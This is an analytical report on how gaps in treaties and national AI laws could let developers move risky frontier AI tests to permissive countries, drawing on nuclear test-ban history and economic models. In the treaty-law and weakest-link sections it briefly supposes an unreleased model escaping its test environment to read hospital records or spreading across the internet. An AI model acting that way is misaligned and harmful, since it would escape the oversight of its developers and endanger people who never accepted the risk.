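# Gaps in international agreements as havens for testing frontier AI systems

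## What treaties bind, where they leave gaps, and what a testing haven is

A treaty is a written agreement between states, and as a rule it binds only the states that have consented to it. Rules on a dangerous technology can therefore differ from one country to the next. A developer who faces a ban, a long wait or close supervision at home may take a test to a country that allows it straight away. This is an example of regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing where or how to act so that a lighter set of rules applies. A permissive jurisdiction is a country, state or special zone whose rules allow a test that others forbid, delay or supervise more closely. It becomes a testing haven if risky tests move there for that reason. Testing havens are relevant to frontier AI systems, the general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability of their time, because any agreement on how to test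 them will probably not include every country at first.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for making treaties. It entered into force in 1980 and has 119 parties, by the United Nations' count. The most relevant provision here is Article 34, under which a treaty creates no duties or rights for an outside state without its consent. An agreement among a group of countries therefore cannot oblige a neighbour outside it to forbid anything. For a duty to bind an outside state, Article 35 requires that the parties intend to impose it and that the state accept it expressly and in writing.

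The exception is that Article 38 allows a treaty rule to bind outsiders as customary international law, the body of rules that grows out of what states regularly do in the belief that the law requires it. Such practice usually takes time to build up, so custom is unlikely to cover a technology that is only a few years old.

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps, signature and ratification. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a practical guide for governments, explains that in most treaties with many members, a signature alone creates no positive duties. A signatory formally consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, generally with no deadline. The time between the two steps allows its government to seek approval at home and pass whatever laws the treaty needs. Even after a parliament votes in favor, the state must deposit a document with the treaty's official keeper, often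 the UN Secretary-General. A state that never signed can usually accede, which has the same legal effect as ratification but takes a single step.

A state that consents to a treaty becomes a party only when the treaty enters into force, which usually happens after a set number of ratifications. Until then, the Vienna Convention calls a state that has ratified a "contracting State". Treaties do not normally apply retroactively, so a test that ended the week before entry into force is not covered.

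In the meantime, Article 18 obliges a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has ratified has the same duty before the treaty enters into force, provided that entry into force is not "unduly delayed". This duty requires much less than compliance with the treaty. The article lists no forbidden acts, and a signatory can end the duty by announcing that it will not join. In August 2026 the European Union was still urging states not to act against the purpose of a nuclear test ban that opened for signature in 1996, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

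Once a treaty is in force for a state, the state must perform its duties under the treaty in good faith and cannot use its own laws as an excuse for failing to do so. It must also apply the treaty across its entire territory unless the treaty indicates otherwise. A government can write lighter domestic rules for a special economic zone, but those rules do not exempt the zone from the treaty.

A party can, however, reduce its duties with a reservation, a statement made on signing or joining that excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state. The Vienna Convention permits reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they conflict with the treaty's object and purpose, and it normally treats twelve months of silence from another state as acceptance. A reservation also changes what other parties owe the reserving state. If country A opts out of a duty to report its tests, country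 B need not report its own tests to A, though B still owes reports to the other parties. Drafters who worry about gaps can ban reservations.

All of these duties fall on states, and they reach private developers only through national law. For example, the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests, whose text appears in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, requires each party "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" certain explosions at any place under its jurisdiction or control, so each state must restrain others as well as itself. Some parties may enforce this much more strictly than others. Permissive jurisdictions can therefore exist among a treaty's parties as well as outside it, and this also applies to the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

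### Three kinds of gap

A treaty gap is a place or activity that an agreement does not reach. Nuclear testing has produced all three kinds:

- The treaty is not in force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 binds nobody yet, because nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires are missing.
- A state stays outside. France and China did not join the 1963 treaty, and they went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980.
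- The text leaves the activity out. The 1963 treaty covers the atmosphere, outer space and water, but it allows an underground explosion that spreads no radioactive debris beyond the state's borders.

The United Nations' *Ending Nuclear Testing* gives these dates and lists the nine missing states: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Wide support has not made up for their absence. CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026), an announcement from the body preparing the treaty's monitoring system, reported 188 signatures and 179 ratifications as of July 2026.

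Governments have used these gaps very unevenly. They made heavy use of the omission of underground tests. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that all the nuclear weapon states kept testing underground after 1963 to develop new weapons. About three quarters of all Cold War test explosions took place underground. The 1996 treaty's failure to enter into force has mattered far less so far. The United Nations counts ten nuclear tests since the treaty opened for signature, all by India, Pakistan or North Korea, the only three of the 44 states required for its entry into force that have never signed it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* describes the treaty as in "a sort of limbo", with an informal ban that the world has largely observed.

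Signing a treaty may restrain governments even before it binds them, or governments that meant to test may have declined to sign. Ten explosions by three countries are too few to tell which explanation is right, but they do show that a legal gap is weak evidence that anyone will use it.

The nuclear record also shows that states can avoid a treaty's limits without moving their tests abroad. After 1963 the treaty's parties mostly changed how they tested, by going underground. They could not move atmospheric tests to a country outside the treaty, because the second paragraph of Article I covers a party's conduct as well as its territory. It forbids parties from "causing, encouraging, or in any way participating in" a banned explosion anywhere.

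### Rules that reach across borders

A single country can do something similar in its own law, within limits. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, traces those limits to the 1927 *Lotus* case, in which an international court had to decide whether Turkey could try a French national after a French ship and a Turkish one collided on the high seas. The court distinguished enforcing a law on another state's territory, which no state may do without permission, from making a law about conduct abroad and judging that conduct in a court at home. Kamminga reads state practice as allowing the second where the state has a sufficient connection to the events.

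A country's jurisdiction ordinarily rests on territory, which lets it regulate what happens inside its borders. Nationality is another well-established basis, and the United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction*, a survey for the body that drafts codes of international law, applies it to corporations as well as people. The effects doctrine, under which a state regulates foreign conduct that has a substantial effect on its territory, is more contested. The United States and the European Union have both relied on it against foreign companies in competition cases. A country whose residents suffered from a test abroad might try the same argument, but states do not agree on exactly what the doctrine covers.

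A home-state rule applies to a country's nationals, whether companies or citizens, wherever they act. Many countries already punish their nationals for offences committed abroad, such as human trafficking. A home-state rule for AI could forbid a company from running a given test in any country. Enforcement is the weak point, because the home government can fine the company at home but cannot send inspectors into a foreign data centre unless the host country agrees. The company might also run the test through a subsidiary incorporated in the host country, and that subsidiary may not count as a national of the home state.

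A market-access rule lets a product be sold in a country only if it was developed or tested in a required way, wherever that happened, so the government acts only on its own territory. Kamminga gives the example of a United States ban on importing fish caught with methods that kill or injure more marine mammals than American standards allow.

A European case shows both the strength of such a rule and its limits. Three makers of cosmetic ingredients had tested on animals outside the EU to sell in China and Japan. Their trade association asked the British courts whether the companies would face criminal penalties for selling products with those ingredients in Britain, then an EU member. The British court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Court's *EU law protects the EU market from cosmetic products* (2016) reports that a government may keep such products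 off the market if the company uses the animal data to prove that they are safe. The location of the tests made no difference, because companies could otherwise get round the ban by testing outside the EU.

Officials can apply this rule by reading the safety file, without entering the foreign laboratory. But the ban covers only results that the company relies on in that file. It would not cover a company that tested on animals abroad and proved safety in Europe by other means. A market-access rule also does little to constrain a developer that does not want to sell in that market or that keeps the product for its own use.

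Other governments may also resist. The United States tried to control foreign companies' dealings with the Soviet Union in 1982 and with Cuba in 1996. According to Kamminga, it eventually suspended enforcement after diplomatic protests and after the affected states passed "blocking statutes" to counter the American laws.

### Two meanings of "testing"

"Testing" can mean trying out a risky system, as with a nuclear explosion or a driverless car on a public road, or it can mean checking a system for safety. Strict rules usually restrict the first and require more of the second, so "the developer moved to avoid testing rules" is ambiguous unless the reader knows which kind of testing the rules covered. In "testing haven", the word always means trying out a risky system. The same act can be both kinds of testing. Animal tests of cosmetics are safety checks that European law restricts because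 of the harm they do, and an engineer who wants to know whether an AI system can break into computer networks may have to let it try.

For AI, the work falls into stages that expose different people to risk. In training experiments, a developer trains models, often small ones, to learn what a method does. In internal use, the developer runs a system for its own work, such as writing software, before or without releasing it. In pre-deployment evaluation, the main safety check, staff or outside experts look for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release. In a limited release, the developer lets some members of the public use the system and watches what happens. A limited release is a field trial, meaning a trial that can affect people outside the developer's staff. Internal use can also become a field trial if the system can act on the outside world. The stages need not come in this order,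 and each could take place in a different country.

The law already treats some of these stages differently. The EU's AI Act, which is legislation rather than a treaty, exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not "testing in real world conditions", according to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. An explanatory passage in the Act, published by the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that a system is exempt if its makers built it solely for scientific research, but not merely because researchers use it.

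The boundary is unclear. The trade article *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that the Act gives no general definition of real-world conditions. The article describes a hospital system that collects live data but shows its output to nobody, which may or may not count as a real-world test.

### When a permissive place becomes a haven

A testing haven exists when the rules differ between two places, a test moves because of that difference, and the test then runs with less oversight than it would have had at home. People often use "haven" more loosely, for any country where a company does something that would be harder at home, but the narrower definition is more useful because an investigator can check each condition separately.

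Finding out whether the rules differ is mostly a matter of reading them as they stood on the day of the test. The comparison has to include national law as well as treaties, since two countries outside every treaty can still have very different rules. British nuclear tests show why the condition that the rules differ is needed. Britain tested abroad, mainly in Australia at first and later in the United States. A treaty gap was not the reason, because no treaty banned nuclear tests anywhere when Britain began testing in 1952, and after 1963 Britain and the United States were parties to the same ban.

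The motive is the hardest part to establish. Companies also go abroad for cheap electricity, skilled staff, good weather or government subsidies, and a company that moved for lighter rules has little reason to say so. Useful evidence includes a refusal at home shortly before the move, a rule change shortly before it, or a statement by the developer. Theorists describe the choice using the relocation condition, which compares the savings from lighter rules with the cost of moving plus the expected penalty. A move can meet this condition even if the company made it for another reason.

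Oversight needs a separate check because it depends on practice as well as law. Officials may watch every trial of a technology that no law covers, or a strict law may go unenforced because nobody is assigned to apply it. Checking oversight therefore means finding out who approved the test, who could have stopped it, and who learned the results. If the home country bans the test outright, the comparison has to use the nearest test that the country permits.

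A haven is harmful only if a fourth condition holds: the risk falls on people who did not accept it. This condition is independent of the other three. When the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands in 1954, the fallout contaminated local civilians and a Japanese fishing boat, but no treaty restricted such tests anywhere at the time. Conversely, a developer may go abroad for a lighter rule, recruit informed volunteers and harm no one else. A trial that is lawful in the host country may also be well supervised there, sometimes better than at home, and in that case the country is not a haven.

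A host government can consent to a test without asking the people who live nearby. The people an AI test puts at risk may live far away, even in other countries, because a system with internet access can affect people anywhere.

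## Which rules on frontier AI testing bind which countries

As of early December 2026, no treaty devoted to AI is in force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has drafted what it calls the first legally binding treaty on AI (Council of Europe, 2026), but too few signatories have ratified it. The rules that developers must follow come from the EU, a few American states and China. Most require developers to check their systems for safety or to publish how they do so. They seldom forbid testing a risky system, so developers usually have little legal reason to move such tests abroad.

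| Instrument | Whom it binds | In force? | What it provides on testing | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | Nobody yet; only the EU has ratified | No | Safety checks before first use "where appropriate" | Most research before release; national defence |
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply AI in the EU, wherever their headquarters | Yes, in stages | Evaluation of the most capable general-purpose models | Research before release, except real-world tests |
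| California, New York and Illinois laws | Developers of the largest models | Enacted 2025–26 | Risk assessment; outside evaluators in Illinois only | Government approval before release |
| White House accord | Six companies, by promise only | Not legally binding | Outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 | Penalties |
| Three bills in the US Congress | Nobody yet | No | Evaluations, with power to block dangerous models | Binding safety standards, in one of the bills |
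| China's generative AI measures | Companies that serve the public in China | Yes, since 2023 | Security assessment of services that could sway public opinion | Research that the public cannot use |
| Britain | No frontier developer as such | No such law | Government tests, with the company's consent | Any duty to test before release |
| US-China dialogue | Neither government, legally | Talks only | Comparison of reviews before deployment | Any rule on testing |

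Legal texts show which developers a rule binds, but not whether those developers move their testing to another country to avoid it. A developer may stay in a country with a strict rule because its staff and computers are there. The texts still narrow the search for testing havens, since a developer can only escape a rule that restricts it.

### The Council of Europe convention

The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. It enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which begins once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states (Council of Europe, 2024). Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the treaty's page in a Dutch government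 database, still listed no other ratification in October.

The EU is not a member state of the Council, so at least four more signatories, including three member states, must ratify the treaty. Even if four ratified it in December 2026, it would not enter into force until April 2027.

The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel have signed the treaty, but signing does not yet commit them to its duties. China has not signed and took no part in the negotiations. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) lists eleven states outside the Council of Europe that did take part. Any other non-member can join only once the treaty is in force and the parties have unanimously agreed to invite it. China, India and the United Arab Emirates are in this group, so they could not join today.

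Under Article 3(3), the treaty does not cover research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless "testing or similar activities" have "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". The treaty would normally not cover a developer that studies a model on isolated computers, but it would probably cover one that tries an unreleased hiring system on real applicants.

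Frontier systems are harder to classify. An unreleased model that escapes from its test environment and reads a hospital's records has interfered with the patients' privacy. But the paragraph's criterion is the potential for interference, and it does not specify how likely an escape must be before the test counts. It is also unclear whether a company that gives a model only to its own engineers has made it available for use, which the explanatory report lists as a separate stage between testing and deployment.

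Despite the research exemption, Article 25 requires parties to share relevant information about AI's effects on human rights, including effects that appear in research. Article 16, which covers safety checks, requires them to mandate testing before a system's first use "where appropriate".

Private companies build most frontier systems, and here the treaty gives each party a choice. A party must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies it must "address risks and impacts", and it must declare how: by applying the treaty's main principles and obligations to them, or by taking "other appropriate measures". Three signatories have made declarations so far, and Overheid.nl reproduces them:

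- Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private companies.
- The EU will apply them through its AI Act, to companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available there or use them there. The declaration does not mention companies that only develop a system in Europe.
- Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", which it does not specify.

Two parties could therefore treat the same private trial differently without either breaching the treaty. Britain and the United States have made no declaration, and they need not choose until they ratify. A party can also change its declaration at any time.

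The treaty does not cover national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities that relate to "the protection of its national security interests", as long as those activities respect international human rights law. Some frontier systems can find and exploit software flaws, so a government could plausibly claim the national security exemption for many tests of them.

Even a party that applies the treaty in full does not have to pass a law on frontier AI testing. According to the explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation, the treaty does not aim to regulate AI technologies as such, and a party may carry out its duties through non-binding measures such as guidance.

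The treaty bans reservations, with one exception for federal states. A federal state can limit its duties to fit its constitutional division of powers, but the treaty must still bind the central government. On matters that belong to the regions, the central government only has to inform them and encourage them to act. This would matter if the United States ratified the treaty, because the main American laws on frontier AI are state laws.

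A state can also name the territories to which the treaty will apply. Ukraine has used this option to exclude the areas under Russian occupation. Another government could in principle use it to exclude a territory where it wanted lighter rules.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act matters much more to developers than the convention, because it is already law and reaches companies outside Europe. It is largely a market-access rule, covering any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market.

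The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those classed as posing "systemic risk", to evaluate them for dangerous abilities and reduce the risks they find. A code of practice explains how companies can meet these duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the EU's rules broader than those of any American state. The EU's rules can apply to smaller models, and their list of risks includes large-scale manipulation as well as cyberattacks and weapons. But the Act allows developers to evaluate their own models without an outside evaluator.

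The EU AI Act exempts most work before release, so a developer has no need to move closed experiments out of Europe. But a company that wants to try a risky system on members of the public could avoid the Act's conditions by trying it first in a country without them.

The EU's ban on animal-tested cosmetics discourages companies from moving tests abroad, because they cannot rely on those tests to sell their products in Europe. The AI Act does not similarly bar a model that its developer first tried out on people abroad. The developer must evaluate the model before selling it in Europe, but by then the people abroad have already borne the risk. Delayed AI releases in Europe are a different response to the Act, since a company can delay a release without moving any tests.

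### The United States

No federal statute requires an American developer to test a frontier system before release. California and New York enacted laws in 2025 that partly fill this gap, and Illinois approved one in 2026. According to CSIS, all three laws require the developer to write a safety framework, publish it (with redactions if necessary), assess the model's dangerous capabilities and take steps to reduce the risks. The laws target disasters, with thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

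*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the California approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. Of California, New York and Illinois, only Illinois requires an outside evaluator. Legislators included the same requirement in drafts of the California and New York laws but removed it, in New York after fierce opposition. Developers in those two states need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and no later frontier AI bill in the three states has included that requirement.

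These differences could give a company a reason to avoid an Illinois audit, but it has hardly any reason to move an experiment because of them, since the duties are to assess, reduce and disclose risks.

The federal government has relied mostly on agreements with companies. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly considered a government review before release. The order it issued in June created only a voluntary framework. Five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) have agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate their models before release.

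On 29 September, President Trump signed an AI safety accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. On 3 December they agreed the first deadlines. By 31 December each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, and the news outlet Semafor calls the accord "nonbinding" (quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*).

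It is unclear how voluntary these arrangements are in practice. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three proposals in Congress, one of which would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. They say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, American companies already wait for the government's agreement before a release, although no statute requires them to.

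All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in who does the testing and at what stage:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, relies on independent organisations to verify models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, also relies on independent organisations, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
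- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release.

The SAFE draft would do the most to change a developer's incentives. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. A company that wanted to continue that research would then have a reason to move it abroad. Whether moving would help would depend on how the final text treated foreign subsidiaries. Most of the measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, giving companies time to prepare, but the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

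### China and Britain

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the Chinese public a service that could sway public opinion. The measures do not cover research and development that the public in China cannot use. As under the EU's rules, the main duties come with release, and a developer has wide freedom to experiment before then.

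A newer Chinese proposal could affect relocation more directly. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* reports that two ministries want to add 23 AI-related technologies to the country's export-control list because of the risk that AI technology could escape control or spread improperly. According to CSIS, the United States used export controls on 12 June 2026 to block access by non-US citizens to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Neither measure regulates testing, but a developer will find it harder to run a test in another country if it needs a licence to send its technology abroad or cannot let foreign staff use a model.

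Britain has a respected government testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), but no law requires frontier developers to cooperate with it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that AISI is not a regulator and depends on companies' goodwill. Companies do give AISI access, and it recently found that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours. But a company could refuse access to its next model, or release it despite AISI's concerns. The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's framework, including no power to demand access or halt a deployment, and insufficient controls on training and on internal use before release.

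The government's public position has shifted during 2026. In April a member of parliament asked about independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive abilities. The minister replied that nearly all AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In practice this means that existing regulators, such as the communications regulator Ofcom, enforce the rules in their own fields. By September the government sounded more open to a new law. A spokesperson warned against assuming that the existing framework "will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). In a letter to the committee, the AI minister kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

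The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, took a firmer line in a BBC interview on 6 December, rejecting a legal duty of independent testing before release as "counter-productive" (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*). He worried that Britain might take a legal step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to remove the risks (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

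The committee agrees with Reynolds that the firms developing most of the leading models, which are headquartered in the United States and China, are outside Britain's jurisdiction. But its chair, Liam Byrne, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, which would be a market-access rule. The disagreement is therefore mainly about bargaining power. Byrne's approach works if British customers are worth more to a company than a compulsory test would cost it. Companies that already let AISI test their models might not find a legal duty much more expensive. But Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created.

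Reynolds fears that products will not be released in Britain, which is not evidence that risky tests move there. Britain is more permissive than Illinois about safety checks, but an American developer would gain little by moving a trial to London, because US federal law does not require such checks either.

### The US-China dialogue

A rule that bound both the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers, but so far the two governments have agreed only to talk. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred term for AI, and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Chinese government confirmed the channel in a one-page statement with few details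 (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*), and both sides expected the dialogue to meet in November.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans in a speech on 10 November. EconoTimes reports that he expected the two countries to compare how they review advanced models before deployment and how they keep people responsible for oversight. The incident channel, which he still described as a plan, would let either government quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models.

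Comparing reviews could help each government learn which safety checks the other's developers run, and might eventually lead to common standards, but it would not oblige anyone to run a check. The incident channel would operate only after something had gone wrong, so it would not stop a developer from starting a risky trial in either country.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Stan reports that the United States has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and the British committee wants the government to use the position to secure a global convention on AI safety. Unless the United States changes its position, such a convention would probably not include it, even though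 many of the leading developers work there.

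## Theoretical models of when risky work moves

If a group of countries agreed on AI safety rules without the United States, developers inside and outside the group would face different rules. Whether risky tests then moved would depend on how developers and governments responded. Most of the relevant models come from economics and political science, and few deal directly with AI testing. They mainly help identify the facts that would make a testing haven likely or unlikely.

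### The developer's choice

The relocation condition puts the choice in one line. A developer gains by moving a test when

S > R + qL

S is the money and time the developer saves under the lighter rules, and R is the cost of moving. L is the loss the developer suffers if its home state punishes the test or a country where it wants to sell rejects the result. The probability of that loss is q, so qL is the expected penalty.

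Suppose a developer's home country requires a six-month review. Each month of delay costs the developer $5 million, so S is $30 million. Moving the test costs $5 million, and losing the developer's main market would cost $400 million. If the chance of that loss is 5%, the expected penalty is $20 million. The expected cost of moving is then $25 million, less than the $30 million saved, so the developer moves the test. If the chance is 10%, the expected cost is $45 million and the developer tests at home. A 6.25% chance is the break-even point.

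At 5%, the home government could keep the test in the country by shortening the review to four months, doubling the chance of a penalty, or raising the loss above $500 million. These changes do little when L is small, as it is for a developer with few sales or assets in the strict country. If the government bans the test outright, moving saves the developer more than a delay, because S then includes the whole value of a test it could not otherwise run.

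For AI, R may be low because engineers can remotely run a model on rented computers in another country. Export controls, such as those the United States placed on two Anthropic models in June 2026, raise R.

Competition raises S, since each month of delay hurts a developer more when a rival is close to winning. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They were playing a simplified game and could not relocate, so the result suggests only that trailing developers may be most tempted by looser rules.

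The condition leaves out harm to other people. If the test in the example also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $100 billion of damage to the public, the expected damage would be $100 million. The developer would still move the test to gain $5 million, unless a court or regulator could make it pay for the damage. The condition also assumes that the developer is indifferent to risk and can estimate q. A cautious company might stay at home at 5%, and one that thinks nobody will find out might move regardless of the penalty.

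### How governments respond

The calculation so far takes each country's rules as fixed, but governments can change them to attract developers. In a race to the bottom, one country weakens its rules, some developers move there, and the countries they left weaken theirs to win them back. Eventually every country has weaker rules and none has a lasting advantage.

CeSIA's *International Governance*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, describes governments holding back from strict rules because they fear falling behind, which can happen even if no developer moves. Tshilidzi Marwala goes further in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), claiming that developers who find safety audits too burdensome may move to countries with fewer restrictions. He presents no data on how many have done so.

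A race to the bottom depends on three conditions. First, developers must be mobile enough for differences in rules to decide where they work. If staff and data centres keep them where they are, a country that weakens its rules takes on more risk without attracting developers. Second, governments must value the jobs, taxes or prestige more than the safety they give up, which is more likely if most of the harm would fall on foreigners. Third, governments must be unable to agree on a common minimum standard.

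The rival theory is that differences between rules are useful. People disagree about how much risk to accept, so developers and residents can sort themselves among places that suit them, an idea economists associate with Charles Tiebout. Governments can also learn from one another's results. *Techno-Federalism* (Wu, 2025) describes something like this within the two leading AI powers, where American states have led on AI regulation and Chinese local governments have been pivotal in experimenting with AI policy.

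Sorting works only if the people who accept a risk also bear it, and learning works only if other governments can see what happened. A trial of driverless cars meets both conditions fairly well, since a crash is local and hard to hide. A test of an AI system that can attack computer networks meets neither, because the victims could be in any country and the developer may be the only one who knows the result.

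The third possibility is that a strict rule spreads. Under the "Brussels effect", companies apply a large market's rules everywhere because separate versions of a product would cost more. CeSIA distinguishes this *de facto* form from a *de jure* form, in which other governments copy the law. The standard example is the EU's data protection law. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) notes that Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft adopted EU privacy policy to keep their access to the European market, and that the law influenced regulation in at least 120 countries.

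The Brussels effect requires a market too valuable to leave, a regulator that can detect violations, and a product that is expensive to split into versions. The last requirement matters most for testing. A developer that evaluates a model for European regulators can use the same results everywhere, so safety checks should spread easily. A ban on risky trials is much easier to confine to one market, because the developer can run the trial elsewhere and still sell the model in both places, as it can under the EU's AI Act. The Brussels effect is therefore more likely to produce common safety checks than to end testing havens.

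### Four outcomes for AI regulation

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold combine these possibilities by treating regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade, and the government either tolerates the evasion or steps up enforcement, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad. Finally, a company may leave the market. The outcome in each country is no regulation, compliance, partial evasion or withdrawal.

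When many countries are involved, they also compete for investment, and companies can set one government against another. The framework has four global outcomes, and the last column of the table shows how the relocation condition applies to each.

| Global outcome | When it arises | Likely effect on moving a test |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Compliance is cheap and large scale matters little | Some tests move, because governments tolerate a degree of arbitrage |
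| International harmonisation | Differences between rules become costly for companies and governments | S shrinks inside the group, but countries outside it stay attractive |
| One market's rules spread (the Brussels effect) | A large market regulates early and strictly | L rises, if the rules cover how developers tested the product |
| Global fragmentation | Countries insist on their own rules whatever the cost | A foreign test is worth less, because its results may not count at home |

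The underlying article, *AI regulation* (2025), describes a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. A government that tolerates foreign rules lets companies exploit the differences, while one that insists on its own rules splits the market. Lancieri and colleagues expect some clubs of like-minded countries to harmonise their rules, despite a general pull towards isolation. They consider a worldwide regime or a Brussels effect for AI unlikely in the short to medium term. The separate European, American and Chinese rules of late 2026 fit that forecast, though the four categories are so broad that almost any set of laws would fit one of them.

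The framework's most useful addition is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Capture lowers q without changing the law, so a treaty member could itself become a testing haven. Lancieri and colleagues argue that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so blocked enforcement of EU data protection law. They also suggest that American deregulation in January 2025 may have invited companies to move operations to the United States, but they name no company that moved.

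### When one gap is enough

How much damage a treaty gap can do depends on how the harm arises. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguished ways in which separate efforts combine into a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it. Often the efforts simply add up. Cuts in greenhouse gases work this way, so it hardly matters whether a country as small as Monaco takes part. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest effort decides the result for everyone. If each resident of a low-lying island builds a section of the sea wall, the lowest section determines whether the island floods. Under a best-shot rule, only the largest effort counts, as when one country's vaccine can protect the rest.

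The economist Scott Barrett has pointed out that failed states can be the weakest links in global efforts. Eradicating polio requires every country to take part, so a single government that cannot run a vaccination campaign can make the whole effort fail.

For some AI tests, the total harm is roughly the sum of the harm in each country. If companies try out a biased hiring system on applicants in several countries, a treaty that covers most of the applicants prevents most of the harm. Other tests could cause harm worldwide from a single place, by letting a system spread across the internet or helping someone to release a new pathogen. An agreement covering 95% of the world's developers could still fail completely to prevent this kind of harm, because a single developer outside it could run such a test.

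Weakest-link problems are usually easier to solve than other public-goods problems, because anyone who contributes less than the rest lowers their own protection along with everyone else's. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed in laboratory games that people free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. But a country that hosts a risky AI test may have less reason to prevent it, because the country can earn money from the test while most of the possible damage falls elsewhere. It may also believe that the test is safe.

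A simple formula shows how the risk grows with the number of hosts. If each of n countries has a chance p of permitting a disastrous test, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one permits it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2%, the formula gives about 10% for 5 hosts and 49% for 33, roughly the number of countries with large AI data centres. The 2% is an illustration, not an estimate. The formula assumes that someone brings a dangerous test to each host, although few companies can build a frontier system.

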